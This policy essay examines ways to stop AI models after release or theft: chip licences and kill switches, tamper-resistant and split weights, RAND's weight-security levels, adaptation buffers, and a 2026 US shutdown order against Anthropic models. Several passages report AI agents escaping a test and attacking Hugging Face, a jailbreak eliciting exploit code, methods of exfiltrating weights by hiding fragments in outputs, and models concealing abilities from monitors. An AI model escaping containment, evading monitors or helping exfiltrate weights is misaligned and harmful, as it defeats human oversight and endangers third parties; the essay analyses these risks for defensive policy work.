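Congress is close to requiring location checks or similar monitoring for exported chips, but not licences. The Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in May 2025, is meant to catch chips that smugglers divert to China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* describes the original bill as allowing for the possibility of remote kill switches. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

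In June 2026, the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to the House defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*). The amendment would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a trusted company's statement that it can account for all its chips, or a timed location check. The amendment explicitly does not direct the department to require kill switches, geofencing (restricting where a chip works) or physical changes to hardware for location checks, or to regulate chips inside the United States.

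Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the act to the annual defence bill on December 3. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but its leaders had not released the final text of this one as of December 4. If that text keeps the June limits, the act could help investigators by letting the department keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but it will not stop a stolen model anywhere. The record may also have gaps. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version calls for periodic inspections without requiring them to be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

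Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, wants to go further with a bill he plans for next year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). It would require operators of advanced GPUs to hold a licence and have that licence verified before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to what CNAS proposed.

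Such a bill would meet opposition from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips. The company's August 2025 post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, calls a built-in kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and compares it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Its main argument is that a switch that works on every chip is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The post cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. It adds that hospitals and air-traffic systems use NVIDIA's GPUs.

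The security argument is serious. Someone who sabotaged the licensing office could stop thousands of legitimate machines, and a government could abuse the same power. Limiting licences to data-centre AI chips would spare most medical scanners, and chips that slowed down instead of stopping would make mistakes less harmful. But NVIDIA also objects to any control that works without the user's consent, and no redesign could satisfy that objection and still stop a thief.

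NVIDIA has been more flexible about location tracking. On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that rent out its GPUs) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Bloomberg judged this a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA said in 2025 that its fleet software only reads data from a GPU and can't change how the GPU operates.

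Even if Congress required licences tomorrow, the chips companies have already bought would lack the feature. A firmware update might add a weak version to some of them, but it would be up to the owners to install it, and someone running a stolen model wouldn't. Old chips would remain useful to thieves for years, particularly if developers keep finding ways to run models on less hardware.

Disabling a chip also stops whatever else its owner uses it for, and whoever has the stolen copy can move it to another chip. A regulator would first have to know which chips were running the copy, just as it would before sending an order to a data centre. A FlexHEG device might eventually check the model itself and block it from running, but it would have to recognise derivatives as well as exact copies.

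### Weights that resist harmful changes

A developer that publishes a model for everyone to run has no key to withhold, so researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained a small language model to identify people's professions from short biographies while making it hard to retrain the model to identify gender. During training, they repeatedly simulated the unwanted retraining and adjusted the weights so that the retraining would work badly. The resulting model is a poor starting point for that one task, but it doesn't erase itself, despite the paper's title.

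Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, applies a similar idea to the safeguards of larger models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) explains how it works. In each round of training, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, measures how harmful the resulting model is, and changes the original weights so that a similar attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights and A(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, the training roughly minimises

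H(A(θ)) + λR(θ),

where H measures harmfulness after the attack, R measures the loss of ordinary abilities, and λ sets how much the second matters relative to the first. Without R, the easiest solution would be a model that was useless for everything.

Another method, SEAM, links harmful and harmless tasks during training so that fine-tuning the model to do better at the harmful ones damages its general performance. An attacker might still get a model that was willing to help, but it would be much less capable.

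In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues instead removed material related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models withstood more than ten times as much harmful fine-tuning as models with earlier defences added after training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information when someone included it in the prompt.

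These methods make misuse harder, which may deter a casual user. They don't reliably stop someone who has a copy, some skill and enough determination, and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports weaknesses in both TAR and SEAM.

It's also hard to tell which defence is best. *TamperBench* (2026) finds that researchers have proposed dozens in the past several years but tested them with different attacks and measures, and it offers a common set of tests. Developers rarely publish such results for their own models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. A regulator deciding whether a published model was safe to leave in circulation would usually lack this evidence.

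Even a perfect safeguard of this kind wouldn't be a recall, because the developer must decide before release which abilities to protect against and can't extend the protection to downloaded copies if someone later discovers a different danger. A thief may also take a copy without the safeguard, since developers often have earlier versions that lack it.

### Keeping back part of the model

A developer can also keep part of the model to itself, which requires no special chips. A large model processes text through a series of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. The customer could run most of the layers while the developer ran a few on its own server. For every fragment of text, the customer's machine would send its intermediate numbers to the developer and wait for the result. If the developer stopped replying, the copy would stop at the next fragment.

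If each exchange takes 50 milliseconds, an answer of a thousand fragments takes 50 seconds longer. The customer also needs a constant connection to the developer, which defeats much of the purpose of private deployment. The intermediate numbers can reveal something about the customer's text. *SECO* (2024) addresses this privacy problem by having the user and a gateway server jointly compute the first layers under encryption. The gateway and two remote servers then compute the rest. This protects the data but requires more computation and communication.

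Someone who holds most of a model may also be able to rebuild the missing part. *Split HE* (2022) tested this on a design that gave the user the middle of a model in readable form. The attacker trained replacements for the beginning and the end. How well this works depends on the model and where it is split. If the developer keeps back a larger share, rebuilding is harder, but the developer then does more of the computing and may as well host the whole model.

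*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) has many participants each run a part of the model, and changes the parts over time so that pieces from different moments don't fit together. A simple case with two parts shows how this can work. Suppose that one part multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂. The system picks a random matrix T that has an inverse and replaces the parts with TW₁ and W₂T⁻¹. The complete calculation is unchanged, because

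(W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) = W₂W₁.

But an old copy of W₁ no longer works with the new second part, so a thief who broke into one site in March and another in April would have two pieces that didn't match.

Splitting a model provides an off switch only if someone with the authority to shut it down holds an essential piece. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) considers models that volunteers train and run together, and that nobody can extract with less computing than training a new one would take. This design would protect the weights from governments as well as thieves. No single participant could halt such a model, which is the "no-off problem" in the title.

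### How much each holder could still do

| Holder | Encrypted weights | Chip licences | Tamper-resistant weights | Split model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest licensee | Copy stops when the key expires | Chips stop, along with their other work | Copy keeps running | Copy stops almost at once |
| Careless licensee | A leaked file is unreadable | Help only if the recipient's chips need licences | May deter casual misuse by the recipient | A leaked part is incomplete |
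| Criminal | No effect once the weights are decrypted | Could work on new chips that someone identifies | Extra cost and effort | Must steal or rebuild the rest |
| State | No effect once the weights are decrypted | Unlikely to hold | Little effect | Might steal or rebuild the rest |

An honest licensee would probably obey a letter asking it to stop running the model, so a built-in control mainly saves hours, which could matter if the model were an agent already attacking other computers. The control would also work if the licensee's managers were slow to believe the warning.

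The gain is larger with a careless licensee, because encryption makes a leaked file useless to anyone who downloads it. Encryption also protects the model from competitors, which gives developers a commercial reason to offer it. A law requiring it for private deployments of the most dangerous models would therefore probably meet less resistance than chip licences.

A criminal who steals the encrypted file from a bank gets nothing useful. But if the criminal steals readable weights from the developer, only chip controls could stop that copy, and they would have to be on the chips the criminal uses. Many chips won't have them for the next several years.

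A state has the resources to take chips apart and look for their keys, and one with its own chip industry may not need licensed chips. Chip licences could give it a reason to build that industry faster. Slashdot reported that Chinese officials have alleged that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors. A government that believes this would probably not run a stolen model on hardware that the US government can turn off.

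## The case for treating lost weights as gone for good

Encryption and chip licences can't stop someone from running stolen, unencrypted weights on ordinary servers, and a court can't act against a copy that nobody has found. Some researchers conclude that developers and governments should plan as though they will never get lost weights back. These researchers would put most of the effort into securing weights before a loss and preparing for what people might do with the model afterward. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes an earlier leak of a leading model as irreversible and discusses only how to prevent further leaks.

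The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A developer can't reliably tell when someone has copied its weights, or how many more copies the thief has made.
2. Anyone who keeps one copy can replace all the copies that other people lose.
3. A developer should therefore decide whether to train, store or publish a model as if it could never undo the loss of the weights.

### How well the argument holds

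Copying weights is hard to detect because the original stays where it was. RAND notes that most intrusions by persistent, well-resourced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean thefts are rare, or that victims don't notice or don't announce them.

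Defenders have a better chance during the theft, because the file is large. If hardware limits the storage system's output to one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy two terabytes over the network. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds that a model server does predictable work, mostly multiplying matrices and sending out text, so anything else should stand out.

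An attacker who controls the server could respond by hiding fragments of the weights in its answers. At a billion answers a day with 100 hidden bytes in each, the same file would get out in 20 days. The paper proposes to detect this by verifying the server's answers, but it doesn't cover thieves who upload the weights through a developer's laptop or steal the device that holds them. Once the file is outside, further copying doesn't use the developer's network.

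It is hard to dispute that one copy can restore the rest, unless that copy is encrypted and nobody can open it. But few people own the hardware to run the largest models. Anyone else with the file would have to rent servers, compress the weights, which makes the model somewhat worse, or pass the file to somebody with better equipment. Scarce hardware therefore limits who can use a large model more than who can keep a copy, and it is hardly an obstacle for a state.

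A stolen copy also loses value as other models catch up. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that frontier weights add little value for a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The developer still can't undo the loss, but it makes less difference.

The case for treating weights as gone for good is most convincing when a developer is deciding whether to publish them. A developer that waits can still publish later, but it can't retrieve a published model if someone discovers a dangerous ability. Publishing also leaves the developer unable to see how people use the model. Just Security observes that a hacking campaign by the group GTG-1002 came to light only because the hackers used a proprietary model, which let Anthropic see their activity and cut them off. Waiting also has drawbacks, since honest users go without the model, and it prevents little harm if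 something comparable is already public.

The risk of storing weights builds up over time. If a developer has a 5 percent chance of losing a model's weights in any one year, it has about a 40 percent chance of losing them within ten years. Most old models will be harmless by then, but one that can help design a biological weapon may not be. This strengthens Haggstrom's objection to Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every model it releases.

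The argument is weakest as a reason not to train a model. A developer that refuses to train one gives up all the model's benefits to avoid a theft that might never happen. It would be more reasonable to have the security ready before training ends, which means starting early, because RAND warns that some of the strongest measures could take years to put in place.

### RAND's five security levels

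RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from governments, security companies and AI developers, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, grouped into nine categories. Four of the categories are familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, misusing real credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it, for example through a less secure copy. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on a model's answers. The other four are getting into isolated networks or eavesdropping on them, breaking in physically, attacking through suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting people inside the company. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods. Some are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives full remote control of a device cost $180.

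The researchers then estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and defined a security level (SL) for each class.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy monitored |
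| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except for production use, and eight independent layers |

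A company can't make up for a gap in one category of security by spending more on another. Excellent software security won't help much if an intelligence service bribes an administrator who can copy the weights.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Its experts agreed about the lower levels but not about the top ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted to cut the number to the low tens. The strictest measures slow down research, and a company won't readily accept that if its own advisers doubt the benefit.

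In July 2026, RAND extended the framework beyond weights to algorithmic insights, the technical know-how behind a model, and identified 44 ways to steal them. These insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread throughout an organisation. A rival with enough computing power could use them to train a similar model, and the original developer could not recall the insights any more than it could recall stolen weights.

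### What developers promise and what assessors have found

Developers have accepted that more dangerous models need better protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that every policy it studied in 2024 included a commitment to secure such models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers aim to stop crime syndicates and insiders (SL3), while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

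On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that the ratings came from two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify the story. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, instead puts both companies below SL3.

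Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair complaint about the exact rating, but it has little bearing on whether a state could take the weights. As Faisal notes, Anthropic's risk report in August described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using novel chains of unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard. The company and its critics seem to agree that a determined state might well take the weights.

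Smaller groups may be getting more dangerous too. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company's systems falls far short of stealing its weights, but RAND based its 2024 scores on what attackers could do then and warned that their capabilities might change substantially. If three people with a good model can now attempt what used to take a large team, a company at SL3 may have less protection than that rating implies.

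### What a developer and a government can still do

RAND's 2024 report left harm after a theft outside its scope. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same gap in developers' policies, which concentrate on testing models, setting conditions for release and restricting use, and neglect how organisations would coordinate if those measures failed. Mengesha's explanation is that whoever pays for a better response gets only part of the benefit, which is spread across everyone. Mengesha proposes remedies drawn from fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic planning, including commitments made in advance, shared protocols and standing bodies where companies and governments can coordinate.

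Detailed public plans for responding to stolen weights seem to be rare at best. Developers may have confidential plans, and some secrecy makes sense because a thief could read a published one. But secrecy also prevents outside organizations with a part in the response, such as power companies, from rehearsing it if they haven't seen the plan.

A useful plan would use the fact that the developer still has the same model as the thief and knows from its own tests what the model is good at, and so whom to warn. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer should warn utilities, hospitals and the people who maintain widely used programs. If it can help with dangerous biology, companies that sell synthetic DNA need to know quickly so that they can screen orders more strictly. The earliest warnings would probably have to be private, because a public announcement might tell the thief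 that the developer has noticed.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a warning can be slow even when no weights have been stolen. In *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, James (2026) covers a report that OpenAI took that long to tell the company that OpenAI's models were responsible for the intrusion. Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion itself, but a hospital that had not would have depended on the warning. A government could shorten the delay by requiring developers to report thefts before anyone is hurt, which California's SB 53 does not do.

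Victims can help one another by sharing indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses or malicious files that let others recognise the same attacker. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to extract such indicators from more than 17,000 recorded events and to identify the affected credentials. A government's cybersecurity agency can pass indicators to organisations that the developer has no contact with and combine them with intelligence about who took the weights. Indicators are less useful against a thief who changes tools for each victim.

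The developer can also run its own copy against important software and report the flaws the model exploits to the people who can repair them. This works against every outside copy at once, even if the developer doesn't know where any of them are. However, the thief may fine-tune the model and find flaws that the developer missed, and a repair protects only the organisations that install it.

Defenders may need access to the model too. According to James, the hosted models that refused to help Hugging Face's team were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus. Switching to an open-weight model also meant that no evidence had to leave Hugging Face's own machines. A developer could approve hospitals, utilities and security firms in advance for a version with fewer restrictions, so that refusals wouldn't hold them up during an attack. It would have to choose them carefully, because attackers would also want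 access to that version.

### Resilience and adaptation buffers

All of these responses work better if the defenders started before the theft. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, taking as given how widely it has spread. They sort measures into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a hospital, prosecuting hackers might deter an attempt, repaired software might block it, and offline backups would let the hospital recover if it succeeded. They call a society resilient if it can keep adapting as AI changes.

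In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner offers a way to think about how much time there is to adapt. The cost of building the most advanced model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Toner writes that a task often goes from needing a world-class computing cluster to running on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. A terrorist who wants help with a known pathogen needs only a fixed level of ability, so a policy of keeping that ability from everyone would have to become steadily more intrusive and would still become less effective.

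Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that real nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

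Toner's alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between learning that a dangerous ability is coming and the moment when it is widely available. Suppose that researchers forecast an ability six months before the first model has it, and that an open-weight model matches it a year after that. Defenders then have 18 months to prepare. If someone steals the first model two months after it is finished, the buffer against that thief shrinks to eight months, though it stays at 18 against everybody else. Better forecasting makes the buffer start earlier, and weight security and delayed open releases make it end later. A developer that can't keep its weights safe forever may therefore still protect them long enough for defenders to prepare.

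Toner would use the buffer period to train infrastructure operators, build new defensive tools with the best models, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. Toner offers this list as a sketch and leaves the details to specialists. In 2025, Toner judged that the period had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, so much of it may have passed.

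The idea has since gained support. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond alignment and nonproliferation. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of international research priorities, has a separate chapter on societal resilience, which covers work on incident response.

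Kapoor and his co-authors also argue that people and organisations change more slowly than AI does. This is partly why they expect AI to take time to transform society, but it is also a problem for a strategy of resilience. A hospital needs a budget, staff and perhaps a regulator's approval before it can replace old software, while a small criminal group can start using a stolen model without any of these. If institutions are slow to adapt, an 18-month buffer may be too short unless somebody pays for the work and sets deadlines.

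### Does this view give up too early?

Treating stolen weights as gone for good could make a recoverable loss permanent. In the first days after a theft, the only outside copy may be on one rented server, and the cloud provider could delete it. A developer that assumed the weights were unrecoverable might not look for that server until the thief had sent the file to several other people.

The usual reply is that planning for permanent loss doesn't rule out a search, but the best use of additional staff and money changes as copies spread. Suppose that investigators have a 70 percent chance of eliminating each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of eliminating every copy would be 34 percent if there were three and less than 3 percent if there were ten. They also might not know whether they had succeeded, since a thief can keep a backup in a drawer. It makes sense to search hard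 at the beginning, or whenever there is a good lead, and to move people to defence as the odds get worse.

Defensive work doesn't lose its value in the same way. A repaired flaw stays repaired whether there are three copies or three thousand, and the repair also helps against the next open-weight model that could have exploited the flaw. If Mengesha and Kapoor's group are right, defence has probably also had less than its share of attention, so there should be more easy improvements left to make.

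This reply works much better for hacking than for biological weapons, because a software company can send out a patch in days while a vaccine takes far longer to develop, produce and distribute. Toner admits that the buffer could be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent catastrophic attacks. Toner is also less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, since people have long experience with the misuse of dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves. For models like these, securing the weights before they are lost matters most, and even a 3 percent chance of eliminating every copy might be worth pursuing.

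## The case against emergency shutdown powers

Some critics of shutdown powers think an order would miss the copies that matter. Others worry that it would stop lawful services too easily. People often make both complaints, but the two problems call for different remedies. Legislators can strengthen a power that is too weak or put their effort elsewhere, but a power that officials can easily use against the wrong company needs limits, and strengthening it would make the problem worse.

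### The objection that a switch won't work

A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* argues that a kill switch "assumes a central point of control that AI deployment does not have", because people copy, modify and pass on model weights. The contributor prefers independent real-time audits backed by enforcement. The objection to kill switches is right about stolen and published weights but wrong about hosted models, which most people use and which do have a central point of control.

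National borders also limit what a switch can do. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UK government rejected calls for a kill switch. A British switch would do little about a system built in the United States, as the quotation in that title suggests. Britain could cut off supply to British users, but the developer could keep running the system at home.

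The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out its human controllers. A switch that relied on those passwords would be useless, so a developer would need some other way to cut the servers off. The most likely way for a switch to cause a disaster is for somebody to hijack it, which is also NVIDIA's worry about switches in chips. A hijacked switch in every chip would be more dangerous than one for a hosted model, where the hijacker could cause a serious outage but the developer would still have the weights and could restart the service.

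Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that the July break-in at Hugging Face led lawmakers to the wrong remedy. OpenAI described models so capable that they escaped from a test in pursuit of a goal. Klonick sees an ordinary company that switched off safeguards, set up containment badly and exposed an outsider to harm, with no clear liability. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that accept an industry's grandest claims and so help advertise its products. A kill switch fits the story of a machine that is too powerful, but Klonick would instead require incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal testing, and liability for harm to third parties.

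Klonick is probably right that OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time in the weeks before the break-in, and that the people in charge didn't understand that they needed to. But a careless company needs an emergency stop at least as much as a careful one, and Congress could require audits as well. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) already includes a duty to report incidents. Klonick's warning about timing is harder to answer. Laws are difficult to replace once companies have built their compliance around them, even when the laws achieve little. Klonick's example is website cookie notices.

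Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, the company that the agents attacked, also prefers disclosure. According to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, he wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so he has a commercial reason to be wary of shutdown duties. Even so, a reporting duty would have helped Hugging Face more that July than a shutdown order, because for days nobody knew which company to send an order to.

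### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A real case supports the objection that a shutdown power will hit the wrong targets. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it. According to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026), Lutnick also threatened civil and criminal penalties and didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The letter was private until Bloomberg published it on June 16.

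The order covered only foreign nationals, but everyone lost access because it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not check users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian visiting Ohio, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It would also have blocked Americans abroad, whom the order did not cover.

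Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company believed officials issued the directive because they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of it. The jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

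Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. If the result is right, the order took a product away from lawful users while the ability that prompted the order remained available in other models.

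The administration described the same events very differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, the company refused, and officials reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort. Sacks considered the jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work.

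In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the centre changed its mind, the order went beyond its advice, or Anthropic's summary leaves something out.

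The harm went beyond the products that companies had built on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the removal weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Some of the researchers who might have repaired the safeguards were presumably also foreign nationals, so the order, read strictly, denied them access to the model they needed to work on.

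The government lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence, but he kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time". Fable 5 stayed off until the department lifted the controls on June 30, and general access returned the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also refuses harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company promised to give government evaluators more early access to its most capable new models, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to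 Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. For eighteen days, Anthropic had in practice needed the department's approval to sell a model, although no statute required it.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, both described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a company to get a licence for an export when there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia. Officials can do this in a private "is informed" letter, without the public notice and comment that a new rule normally needs.

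Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has sent such letters to chip exporters fairly regularly, usually about particular customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The regulation concerns foreign military intelligence, but the order applied equally to a Canadian paralegal and a Russian officer.

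Using a hosted model is also probably not an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Handing over model weights would probably qualify, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

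The government's best reply may be that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A foreign company could then reproduce some of the model's abilities without obtaining the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the readable source code from it with great effort. The essay suggests that a laborious route to the technology is probably not enough to make access a release.

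Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped somebody build a cyber weapon might count as technology. That would support blocking such answers. To justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

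No court settled these questions while the order was in force. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

### How easily a government could abuse the power

When officials act by private letter and publish no standard, it is very hard to show that a decision was fair, even if it was. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and the company was already fighting that decision in court when the June order came. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order publicly, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar cyber abilities. This doesn't prove that officials wanted to punish Anthropic, and they may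 have acted out of real alarm at what Amazon found.

The order also gave the department influence over companies that never received a letter. An executive order of June 2 had invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, since the scheme was voluntary, Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal". Gregory Meeks, the House committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

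Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act can argue that all this shows why Congress should put the power into law. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes giving the government "clear authority and process". Klaassen and Frazier think it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what they would shut off and when that would be justified, and these are good questions to ask about the bill.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide after consulting two other senior officials. Lutnick had to do less, since Kessler told the committee that "is informed" letters need no sign-off from other departments. But the president appoints all three officials, and the Secretary wouldn't need the other two to agree, so the consultation requirement would slow down a hasty Secretary more than a vindictive president.

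The bill requires one of four kinds of incident to justify a shutdown, which makes it much narrower than its critics tend to assume. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the power more broadly, as covering models that "the government deems too dangerous". The June order probably wouldn't have met the bill's requirement. Amazon's researchers got a model to find software flaws, but the model didn't resist a shutdown, hide anything from its monitors or pursue a goal of its own, and nobody has described deaths or damage close to the bill's thresholds. Weak guardrails aren't on the list of incidents, although Lieu's office says the bill would also deal with a model that has "insufficient guardrails".

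Concealment, which is on the list, would be easier to abuse because it need not have caused any harm. People also disagree about what counts as concealment. A model that does badly on a task might be hiding its ability or might have misread the instructions. An official looking for an excuse could probably find a suspicious transcript from any model with millions of users. Requiring a written finding, with evidence that an independent laboratory had reproduced, would make such abuse harder without causing much delay in a real emergency.

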